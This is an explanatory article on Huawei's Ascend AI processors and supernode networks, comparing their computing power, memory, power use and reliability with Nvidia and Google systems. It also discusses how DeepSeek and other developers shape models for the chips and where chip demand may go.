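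The system fills 16 racks. Twelve hold a total of 48 servers with eight AI processors each, and the other four hold only switches, the devices that route data between servers. The paper describes 336 switch chips inside the servers and 112 in the switch racks, so the system has more switch chips than AI processors. These switches let all the processors send data at full speed at the same time, which engineers call a non-blocking network. A transfer between two servers loses less than 3% of the bandwidth available within one server and takes less than a microsecond longer.

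In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared the system with Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell processors. The table gives its estimates. A petaflops (PFLOPS) is a million billion calculations per second.

| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Huawei relative to Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 384 | 72 | 5.3× |
| Computing, 16-bit | 300 PFLOPS | 180 PFLOPS | 1.7× |
| HBM capacity | 49.2 TB | 13.8 TB | 3.6× |
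| HBM bandwidth | 1,229 TB/s | 576 TB/s | 2.1× |
| Power | 559 kW | 145 kW | 3.9× |
| Computing per kilowatt | 0.54 PFLOPS | 1.24 PFLOPS | 0.43× |

Huawei's system thus had more total computing power and memory than Nvidia's best rack, but used 2.3 times as much electricity per calculation. Some of that electricity powered the network. Nvidia's single rack uses copper connections, but copper can't reach across Huawei's 16 racks. Huawei's system therefore had 6,912 optical modules, or 18 per processor, to turn electrical signals into light and back.

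### UB-Mesh, a cheaper network for thousands of chips

Giving every chip an equally fast path to every other becomes very expensive with thousands of chips. Also in 2025, in a paper on a design called UB-Mesh, Liao and colleagues proposed wiring nearby chips together directly and providing much less bandwidth between distant ones.

They based this on the traffic from training a Huawei model with two trillion parameters. Chips that shared the work of a single layer, or of a single long text, produced 97% of the traffic, and engineers can usually place such chips close together. Copies of the model that learn from different data have to compare results over the longest distances, but they produced only 1.3% of the traffic.

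A UB-Mesh rack holds eight boards with eight processors each. Every processor has a direct link to the seven others on its board and to the seven in the same position on the other boards. That makes 14 links per processor and 448 in the rack, compared with 63 and 2,016 if every processor were linked directly to every other. Data still never has to pass through more than one other processor within the rack. Sixteen racks are linked in the same pattern in a four-by-four grid, for 1,024 processors, and switches join eight such grids into a system of 8,192. About 87% of the cables are copper and roughly a metre long. Each rack also has a 65th processor as a spare.

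Liao and colleagues calculated that UB-Mesh needs 98% fewer large switches and 93% fewer optical modules than a conventional network of switches. The network's share of the hardware cost falls from 67% to 20%. Training runs up to 7% slower, but each dollar spent on buying and running the system yields 2.04 times as much performance.

The costs are Huawei's own figures, and the training speeds come from a simulator that its engineers had matched to prototype hardware. The factor of 2.04 is relative to an expensive network that Huawei might otherwise have built for 8,192 chips, so it doesn't show an advantage over Nvidia. The choice of baseline also weakens the paper's other headline figure, that 64,000 chips keep over 95% of their efficiency. For the largest models in that test, the baseline was a group of about 1,000 chips, so the figure leaves out any efficiency already lost at that size.

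The traffic pattern may not hold for every model either. Many recent models consist of hundreds of specialised parts, called experts, and send each piece of text to only a few of them. If the experts are spread over hundreds of chips, data has to travel constantly between distant chips. Liao and colleagues describe ways to split this traffic over several routes, but Huawei hasn't published enough for outsiders to judge them. Epoch AI points out that the bandwidth Huawei advertises for its newest processors is the rate at which a chip can send data into the network. Data may reach a distant chip more slowly when thousands of other chips are sending too.

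### The Ascend roadmap and what has shipped

Most of the figures below come from Xu's speech and Epoch AI. The 910C's computing figure follows from the efficiency numbers Zuo and colleagues reported. The 960DT's memory figure comes from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

| Processor | Release | Computing, 8-bit | Memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
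| Ascend 910C | 2025 | 1.5 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s |
| Ascend 950PR | early 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 950DT | late 2026 | 1 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s |
| Ascend 960DT | early 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s |
| Ascend 960PR | third quarter of 2027 | 2 PFLOPS | no figure | no figure |
| Ascend 970 | late 2028 | 4 PFLOPS | no figure | 14.4 TB/s |

The Ascend 950 chips that Huawei is now linking together do a third less 8-bit arithmetic than last year's 910C, which they replace. The comparison isn't exact, because the 910C uses whole numbers and the 950 uses a more flexible format called FP8, but Huawei also put much less silicon into the 950. The 910C has two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, many of them reportedly from TSMC, and the 950 has two of about 400. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank the dies because SMIC would have had to throw away too many larger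 ones. The 950 partly makes up for its slower 8-bit arithmetic with 4-bit arithmetic, at 2 PFLOPS, and with links two and a half times as fast as the 910C's.

The two versions of the 950 use the same compute dies but different memory. A language model first reads the user's prompt, a stage called prefill that needs a lot of arithmetic. It then writes its answer piece by piece, a stage called decoding whose speed depends mostly on how fast the chip can read its memory. Huawei sells the 950PR, with its cheaper and slower memory, for prefill and saves the scarce HBM for the 950DT, which handles decoding and training.

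Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 supernodes with the Ascend 910C, up from 300 a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each has the full 384 processors, together they contain over 384,000. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 Ascend processors of all kinds in 2025, when Nvidia sold 4.5 million processors.

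The 950 reached customers on schedule. TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026) reported that Huawei Cloud began renting out clusters of the new chips in China on 30 September and abroad on 30 November. The first cluster built on the 950DT started work in mid-November in a coastal city in southern China. It serves foreign customers and cost a billion yuan, or about $150 million, according to ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026). Huawei has also brought the 960DT forward from the end of 2027 to the first quarter of that year.

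The systems are turning out smaller than Huawei announced. In 2025, Xu promised an Atlas 950 SuperPoD for late 2026 with up to 8,192 processors, in 160 cabinets covering 1,000 square metres. Huawei first showed the system in public in July at a Shanghai AI conference, which Li (2026) had previewed in *Huawei to unveil largest Ascend SuperPoD at Xi-opened WAIC*. Jin (2026) reports in *Представлен суперкомпьютер Huawei Atlas 950 SuperPoD с 256 ТБ памяти* that the version on show had 1,024 processors. That is the size of one UB-Mesh grid. For the Ascend 960, Xu had planned a system of 15,488 processors, but the one Huawei presented in September has 4,096. Larger versions may follow, but a complete 8,192-processor system doesn't seem to have entered service by early December.

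### The newest systems side by side

Nvidia's counterpart in late 2026 is a rack of 72 Rubin processors. Nvidia first called it NVL144, for the number of dies, and later NVL72, for the number of packages. In the next table, an exaflops (EFLOPS) is 1,000 PFLOPS. The smaller Atlas system's computing and HBM figures are calculated from Huawei's per-chip figures, and Nvidia's computing figure from a ratio in Xu's speech. The Rubin rack's power is a rough estimate, based on about 130 kilowatts for the processors plus an allowance for everything else.

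| | Atlas 950, as shown in July | Atlas 950, full size | Nvidia Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | 1,024 | 8,192 | 72 |
| Computing, 8-bit | about 1 EFLOPS | 8 EFLOPS | about 1.2 EFLOPS |
| HBM capacity | about 147 TB | 1,152 TB | 20.7 TB |
| Power | no figure | no figure | about 200 kW |
| Computing per kilowatt | no figure | no figure | about 6 PFLOPS |

Jin's headline describes the 1,024-processor system as several times faster than Nvidia's rack, but in 8-bit arithmetic it would be slightly slower. The headline fits only the full-sized version, which Xu said would have 6.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's rack and 56.8 times as many processors. For the processor ratio, Xu counted each Rubin die separately but counted each Ascend, which also has two compute dies, as one processor. If each package counts as one processor, Huawei would need 114 times as many processors for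 6.7 times the computing power, so one Rubin has about as much computing power as 17 Ascends.

Huawei hasn't published the power use of these systems, but they must do far less computing per watt than Nvidia's. To match Rubin, each Ascend 950 would have to run on about 170 watts, including its share of the switches, optics and cooling. CloudMatrix384 used nearly 1,500 watts per processor. Even if Huawei has halved that, the Atlas 950 does less than a quarter as much computing per watt as Nvidia's rack. In 2025 the figure for CloudMatrix384 was 43%, so the gap has widened.

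Xu also predicted that the Atlas 950 would remain the world's most powerful SuperPoD for years, but Google already had a bigger system. It links up to 9,216 of Google's Ironwood processors, which together deliver 42.5 EFLOPS in 8-bit arithmetic, five times as much as the full Atlas 950. Google's network has a different layout but also favours nearby chips. Huawei isn't the only company that builds very large groups of chips, and Google's are made with a more advanced process.

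### What the strategy costs

China can easily supply the electricity Huawei's systems need. If all 1.5 million Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026 used as much power per chip as CloudMatrix384, they would need about 2.2 gigawatts. China added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024. Even if the new plants, mostly solar and wind, average a fifth of their capacity, the Ascends would need less than 3% of the plants' output.

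The extra electricity is also affordable. Blackwell racks with as much computing power as CloudMatrix384 would use about 242 kilowatts, 317 fewer than Huawei's system. At 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the difference would cost roughly $220,000 a year. By comparison, 384 processors would cost $7.7 million at $20,000 each, the price Epoch AI assumes for an Ascend 950DT.

Optical links are a bigger burden, and Huawei is working to reduce it. Its new 4,096-processor system puts the optical parts right next to the chips, a design called near-packaged optics (NPO). TechNode reports that 5,500 NPO units replace 40,000 ordinary modules and save more than 550 kilowatts. That cuts the power used to move data by about 134 watts per processor, and the total saved would run almost four complete Blackwell racks.

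The main problem is that clusters of weaker chips need more silicon and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). China has plenty of electricity but is short of advanced wafers and HBM. Matching one Rubin rack takes about 1,200 Ascend 950DTs, whose compute dies cover 8.3 times as much area as Rubin's. With 144 gigabytes each, they also need 8.3 times as much HBM. Epoch AI assumes that the first ones have only 96 gigabytes, which would still mean 5.6 times as much. It thinks Chinese HBM will allow 240,000 processors in 2026, equal to about 200 Rubin racks.

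The extra memory is useful for decoding, which depends more on memory than on arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950DT gives as much memory bandwidth per dollar as a B300 but only 30% as much computing. A company that mainly wants to serve an existing model would therefore lose much less by buying Huawei's chips than one that wants to train a new model.

Nvidia also links its processors into clusters, and its customers join thousands of racks through a second, slower network. Epoch AI puts the speed for each processor at 900 gigabytes per second inside a Blackwell rack and 100 between racks. CloudMatrix384 gives each processor about 400, so Huawei has an advantage in jobs that need more than the 72 processors in a Blackwell rack to exchange data constantly. Stronger processors make such jobs rarer, though. One Rubin rack has more computing power than 1,000 Ascend 950s and can keep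 the traffic inside a single cabinet. Nvidia also plans to connect 576 processors, and later 1,152, although its larger racks are reportedly late.

### Failures and software

More parts also mean more failures. Liao and colleagues estimated that in an 8,192-processor cluster with a conventional network, some part of the network would fail every 13.8 hours on average. UB-Mesh would raise that to 98.5 hours, mainly because copper cables break down less often than optical modules. The share of time in which the system works is

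$$\text{availability} = \frac{\text{time between failures}}{\text{time between failures} + \text{repair time}}$$

With 75 minutes per repair, this gives an availability of 98.8% for UB-Mesh and 91.6% for the conventional network. Huawei's engineers say they can find a fault and move the work elsewhere in 13 minutes, which would raise UB-Mesh to 99.8%. The same speed would raise the conventional network to 98.5%, removing most of UB-Mesh's advantage. The estimates cover only cables and switches, but processors and memory also fail, and Huawei needs many more of them for the same computing power.

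Huawei Cloud says its Ascend 950 service can keep a training run going for 40 days and recover from a failure within 10 minutes. No published measurements support this claim so far.

How much of a cluster's theoretical power users get depends on its software. On one Nvidia rack, SemiAnalysis measured 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) per second for each processor with one serving program and 9,228 with another. Programmers have spent nearly two decades refining Nvidia's platform, CUDA. Huawei released its equivalent, CANN, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it years behind. Ren said in 2025 that software was "not a bottleneck" for Huawei, but Xu acknowledged that year that customers had raised many issues with Ascend after DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its R1 model.

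Huawei (2026) announced that it had made all of CANN open source, so outsiders can now find and fix problems themselves. It also said that CANN works with common tools such as PyTorch. The Ascend 950 supports CUDA's style of programming, which should make it easier to adapt code written for Nvidia chips. Chinese developers who can't get enough Nvidia chips have a strong reason to do that work.

### Models served and trained on Ascend

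The best-documented case is DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that Zuo and colleagues ran on 256 of CloudMatrix384's processors. They used 160 for decoding, with one expert on each of the 320 dies, and the other 96 for prefill. Results for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, come from tests that other engineers published.

| Per processor | Ascend 910C | Nvidia H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 5,655 tokens/s | 6,288 tokens/s |
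| Decoding | 1,943 tokens/s | 2,172 tokens/s |
| Time per token while decoding | 49.4 ms | about 55.6 ms |
| Decoding speed per TFLOPS | 1.29 | 1.10 |

Zuo and colleagues emphasised the last row, in which Huawei comes out ahead (a TFLOPS is a thousandth of a PFLOPS). But decoding depends mainly on memory bandwidth, and the 910C has nearly as much bandwidth as the H100 while doing about a quarter less arithmetic, so dividing by arithmetic makes it look better. Per unit of memory bandwidth, Huawei's system produced about 6% fewer tokens per second, though it answered each user a little faster. When the researchers required a token every 15 milliseconds, the speed per processor fell to 538 tokens per second.

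Huawei's network took 149 microseconds to collect results from experts spread over 256 dies, compared with 360 on a cluster of Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. Because so little time was spent waiting, overlapping this communication with other work sped up decoding by less than 10%. Both comparisons are with older Nvidia machines that had only eight processors on each fast network. They show that Huawei had solved a problem those machines still had, but Nvidia's 72-processor racks had largely solved it too.

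The evidence on training is more mixed. Huawei trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend processors, and its researchers reported in 2025 that they used 30% of the chips' theoretical computing power. That is respectable for a model of this type, but Huawei's engineers controlled both the hardware and the software. In January 2026 the Chinese developer Zhipu released GLM-Image, an image generator it had trained entirely on Ascend processors, but that model is much smaller, at about 16 billion parameters.

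DeepSeek had a worse experience when it tried to train its R2 model on Ascend. According to Epoch AI, it couldn't complete a single training run, even with help from Huawei engineers. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. Training is harder than serving a model because thousands of processors have to stay synchronized for weeks, and one failure can stop them all. A company serving a model can run many separate groups of processors, so a failure in one doesn't stop the rest. DeepSeek's attempt came before the Ascend 950 and before Huawei had opened up CANN, so the result may not hold for the newer systems.

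## Designing chips and AI models together

Liao wants chip designers and model developers to plan their products together so that each side can allow for the other's limits, an approach called co-design. Weak chips matter less if the AI models running on them need less computing power. According to The Star, Liao said engineers have to "trade higher complexity for less compute resource consumption". This means model developers do extra engineering work because Huawei can't give them more powerful chips.

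### The 18-level pagoda

Liao's picture of the industry as an 18-level pagoda is meant to show who has to work with whom. 快科技 gave the position of some levels on 3 August:

| Level | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Lowest levels | Ore, sand and basic chemicals, then manufacturing equipment |
| 3 | Transistor structure |
| 4 or 7 | Chip architecture |
| 8–9 | Compilers, which translate programs into instructions for the chip |
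| 10–13 | The software stack, with sparse algorithms on level 12 |
| Top levels | AI models and applications |

The article puts chip architecture on level 4 in one passage and level 7 in another, so the numbering is only a rough guide.

Jensen Huang instead described AI as a cake with five layers on Ezra Klein's podcast in September 2026, as 笔记侠's *黄仁勋最新访谈* (2026) recounts: energy, chips, infrastructure, models and applications. Huang can treat everything up to the finished chip as one layer because Nvidia buys materials, machines and manufacturing from a supply chain that works. Huawei can't take any of those for granted. 快科技's description of the pagoda doesn't include energy, which China has plenty of.

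Liao claims that the weakest level limits the whole pagoda, and he points out that some levels can be changed much faster than others. According to 快科技, changing a chip's architecture takes 18 months and costs 200 to 300 million yuan ($30–45 million), while software engineers can try out a change within hours. A team that tests one software change every six hours could try about 2,200 in those 18 months. Liao concludes that engineers should use software to find out what hardware is worth building.

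Taken literally, the first step would rule out Huawei's own strategy, because no amount of clever software could make up for a weak chip. The contradiction disappears if one looks at how long a calculation takes. When arithmetic, memory access and communication overlap perfectly, the time is

$$T = \max\left(\frac{F}{C},\ \frac{B}{M},\ \frac{N}{L}\right)$$

where *F* is the number of arithmetic operations, *B* the number of bytes read from memory and *N* the number of bytes sent between chips. *C*, *M* and *L* are the speeds at which the hardware does each of these. The slowest of the three sets the pace, as Liao says. Chip designers can raise the speeds, but model developers can also reduce the work.

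Liao partly acknowledges a weakness in the plan. According to DeepTech, he said that a full chip development cycle takes three years, and models can change completely in that time. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with 8-bit floating-point numbers in 2024, but Huawei didn't ship a processor that supported the format until early 2026. Until then, engineers who wanted to run the model efficiently on the Ascend 910C had to convert it to whole numbers.

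### What DeepSeek-V3 saves

An ordinary, "dense" language model uses all its parameters to produce each token. With sparse activation, a model uses only some of them. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion, or 5.5%, for each token. About 98% of its parameters belong to groups of parameters called experts, which are in 58 of the model's 61 layers. Each of those 58 layers has one expert that every token uses and 256 specialised experts, from which a small component called a router picks eight for each token.

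A model needs about two operations per token for each parameter it uses, so V3 needs about 74 billion. A dense model of the same size would need 1.34 trillion, 18 times as many, but it would probably also be better than V3. Meta's Llama 3.1, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, is a fairer comparison. V3 beat it on most of the benchmarks DeepSeek published while doing about one-eleventh of the arithmetic per token.

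DeepSeek trained V3 in 2.8 million processor-hours and put the cost at $5.6 million. That figure assumes a rental price of $2 an hour and leaves out earlier research and failed experiments.

Sparse activation does much less to reduce memory use. The model might use any expert for the next token, so all 671 billion parameters have to stay loaded. At one byte each, they require five Ascend 950DTs or three Rubins, whereas a dense model with 37 billion parameters would fit on a single chip of either type. Huawei is even shorter of high-bandwidth memory than of computing power, so sparse models suit it badly in this respect.

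Serving many users also changes how much a chip has to read. If the router picks experts evenly and independently, the share of experts needed for *b* tokens processed together is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{8}{256}\right)^{b}$$

which is 3% for one token, 64% for 32 tokens and 96% for 100. With 100 users, the system therefore reads nearly the whole model at every step, although each expert handles only about three tokens on average. The chips spend most of their time waiting for memory unless many more users share each step.

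Huawei's chips need smaller batches than Nvidia's to run a mixture-of-experts model efficiently, which helps Huawei a little. An Ascend 950DT can do about 250 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, so it needs about 125 tokens per expert, or about 4,000 tokens in total, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Rubin can do roughly 760 operations per byte and needs about 12,000 tokens. With fewer users, Rubin leaves more of its arithmetic units idle, so its lead shrinks from a factor of 17, its advantage in arithmetic, towards 5.5, its advantage in memory speed.

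Communication between chips also takes time, because the eight experts may sit on eight different chips. For each expert, the system sends out 7,168 one-byte numbers and gets back 7,168 two-byte numbers, which adds up to about 10 megabytes per token over 58 layers. The volume is manageable, but the exchanges have to happen one after another. CloudMatrix384 took 149 microseconds to collect results from 256 dies. At that speed, collecting results over 58 layers takes almost 9 milliseconds per token, not counting the time to send the data out.

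V3 saves memory in a different way. A model stores data about the text it has already processed so that it doesn't have to process that text again. DeepSeek compressed this data to about 70 kilobytes per token, compared with 516 for Llama 3.1. For a document of 100,000 tokens, that means 7 gigabytes instead of 52.

### A cramped flat

Liao praised DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, for choosing this kind of model while others simply added parameters and computing power. According to 快科技, he admired Liang for deliberately taking a more complex route that made training harder. One difficulty is that a router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the others learn little and the chips holding the popular experts delay the rest. DeepSeek dealt with this by continually adjusting the router to favour underused experts.

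Sparse activation predates Liang's work at DeepSeek. Noam Shazeer and colleagues at Google trained a sparse model with 137 billion parameters in 2017. DeepSeek's contribution was to use many small experts and make them work efficiently on restricted hardware.

Liao compared Chinese developers to a family in a cramped flat that has to use every bit of space, and their rivals to a family in a villa. 快科技 quantified the difference, saying that Nvidia's Blackwell has 32 times "redundant" computing power and Ascend only eight times. It didn't say what the multiples are relative to, so they can't be checked.

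V3 is better evidence for the comparison. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which matched the H100 in AI arithmetic but, because of US export controls, had less than half its bandwidth to other processors in the same server. Links between servers were slower still. DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over eight servers and, because communication bandwidth was scarce, designed the model so that each token could visit at most four of them.

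In a 2025 paper, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, Liang and his co-authors reported that up to 20 of the 132 processing blocks on each chip had been busy moving data instead of calculating during training. They asked chipmakers for dedicated circuits to do that work, and for a single network to replace the separate ones inside and between servers. They also wanted more precise addition in 8-bit arithmetic. This is what Liao means by using software to find out what hardware to build, although the chips were Nvidia's. Huawei had already launched CloudMatrix384, whose network is almost as fast between servers as within them.

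### Models made for Huawei's chips

DeepSeek has since moved closer to Huawei. In July 2026, Jing Yang, who covers Asia for the technology publication The Information, said on Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China’s AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026) that DeepSeek had spent much of 2025 adapting its models and software to Huawei's chips. She said DeepSeek had chosen to do this itself, before Huawei knew about it, though many people assumed that the government had ordered it.

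Some of the changes were public. In August 2025 DeepSeek released V3.1 and said its number format was meant for the next generation of Chinese chips, without naming any. The format restricts certain scaling factors to powers of two, which makes the circuits simpler. A month later, an experimental version called V3.2 made the attention mechanism sparse too. In a long text, the model computes attention over only 2,048 selected earlier tokens, about 2% of a 100,000-token text, though it still has to scan all the earlier tokens quickly to select them.

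In Sequoia's podcast interview *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel said that DeepSeek had shaped the experts in V3 for Hopper, the Nvidia generation that includes the H800. He said it had shaped those in V4, its 2026 model, for both Blackwell and Huawei's chip. The shape of an expert matters because chips multiply numbers in blocks of a fixed size. If a chip works on blocks 256 columns wide, an expert with 1,280 columns fills five blocks exactly, but one with 1,300 columns needs a sixth, and 15% of the work is wasted on empty columns.

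Designing for two kinds of chip requires compromises, and even if Ascend serves a model well, it may not be able to train the next one. DeepSeek tried to train R2 on Ascend and failed. According to Huawei, Eric Xu said in September that training tests on the Ascend 950DT were going well and that he expected a lot of training to move to it in 2027.

### Does scarcity give China an advantage?

Huang agrees with Liao that it helps. In a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman around Computex, a trade fair in Taiwan, he said that the lack of computing power had forced Chinese companies to come up with excellent and extremely efficient architectures. Huang has a reason to say this, because he wants to sell to China. Fridman, who had just visited several of the companies, told him they all said they needed more computing power. Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋谈中国 AI 公司* has a Chinese version of the conversation.

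The H800 shows that scarcity can lead to good ideas, but not that developers with plenty of chips lack them. Patel rejected the idea that China is better at co-design, and said Western companies just don't publish what they do. He believes that OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was slightly smaller than V3, though outsiders can't confirm this because OpenAI hasn't published the model's size. He also said that OpenAI moved from designing for Hopper to designing for Blackwell, and that Google shapes each generation of Gemini for a particular generation of its own processors. Google designs both its chips and its models, which gives it even more scope for co-design than Huawei and DeepSeek have.

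Patel says that improving models, software and chips together can turn three twofold gains into a hundredfold one. He gave no calculation for that figure and said the individual gains are hard to separate.

DeepSeek also publishes its methods, which attracts users and outside improvements but makes a lasting lead from efficiency unlikely. Suppose one laboratory has ten times as much computing power as another, and the smaller one finds a way to get five times as much out of each chip. The gap shrinks to a factor of two, but returns to ten once the larger laboratory copies the method. After that, the smaller one keeps an advantage only if the method suits its hardware better.

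Huawei's own leaders still talk as though computing power matters alongside efficiency. Xu said that American developers have more of it, and that Chinese developers need to speed up before they could feel the risks that worry their American rivals. Liao said at the same meeting that six or seven Chinese laboratories would aim to train models with 10 to 40 trillion parameters over the next two years, and that these sizes roughly match the memory of Huawei's systems. This fits the usual memory requirement for training, about 16 bytes per parameter. Models of that size would need 160 to 640 terabytes, which is between the 147 terabytes of the Atlas 950 shown in July and the 1,152 terabytes of the full-sized version. Chinese developers are evidently using sparse activation to build larger models rather than to get by with fewer chips.

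Co-design may matter more for Huawei's sales than for China's position in the race. Patel argues that AI can now write much of the low-level code that used to tie developers to CUDA. He says they are still tied to Nvidia because the best open models have been shaped for its processors and run poorly on Google's. If DeepSeek and others shape their models for Ascend, companies that use those models will have a reason to buy Ascend chips. Similarly, Zhou reports that Guo Ping told new recruits that Huawei's strength is making any customer's model run efficiently on Ascend, not having a large model of its own, and that fast-moving AI technology might weaken Nvidia's hold through CUDA. Supply is still the obstacle to selling more Ascend chips.

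### Who will keep the profits

Liao is less optimistic about the chip business. DeepTech reports him saying that companies selling devices and applications gradually take away chipmakers' profits. These companies set the standards and place the orders. A chipmaker has to guess three years ahead what its customers will want, and bears the loss if it guesses wrong.

So far, the opposite has happened in the AI boom. Nvidia's gross margin is more than 70%, and TSMC and the memory makers have been raising prices. But the large buyers are working to strengthen their bargaining position, and being able to switch suppliers gives them much more power over prices. According to Patel, Anthropic trains mostly on Google's processors and serves its models largely on Amazon's Trainium chips and on GPUs. He expects Google to make more than ten million of its own processors a year within two years.

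Liao also thinks that part of today's chip demand is a bubble. According to DeepTech's summary, he argues that demand has soared because nobody yet knows which model companies will win, so all of them are buying. Once a few dominate, the buying will slow and the survivors will push chip prices down. In China, for example, if only three of the six or seven laboratories he mentioned survived and each kept spending what it does now, demand for training would fall by half or more. The argument is rather disinterested, since Huawei sells chips to these companies.

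Huang said on Klein's podcast that supply is unlikely to catch up with demand in the next two or three years. After that, he said, buyers might take six months or a year to absorb what they have bought. Because he sells more chips than anyone, his forecast needs support from other sources.

The strongest support is that demand for chips grew as AI became cheaper. In January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day because investors expected DeepSeek's efficient models to reduce that demand. Patel estimates that the cost of a given quality of AI has been falling about 60-fold a year, yet customers keep moving to the best models even when those cost more. Laboratories may do less training if they merge, but the computing needed to serve models depends on how much people use them, whoever owns them.

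This is a good reply to the idea that efficiency destroys demand. It's weaker against Liao's actual claim, because one would also expect a chip shortage in a bubble, when every company orders as much as it can. Huang said that the spending pays off only if ordinary businesses such as retailers, banks and builders earn real returns from AI. The two men may disagree mainly about how long a slump would last. If a chip takes three years to develop, one started now will reach the market around 2029, when even Huang thinks a glut is possible.
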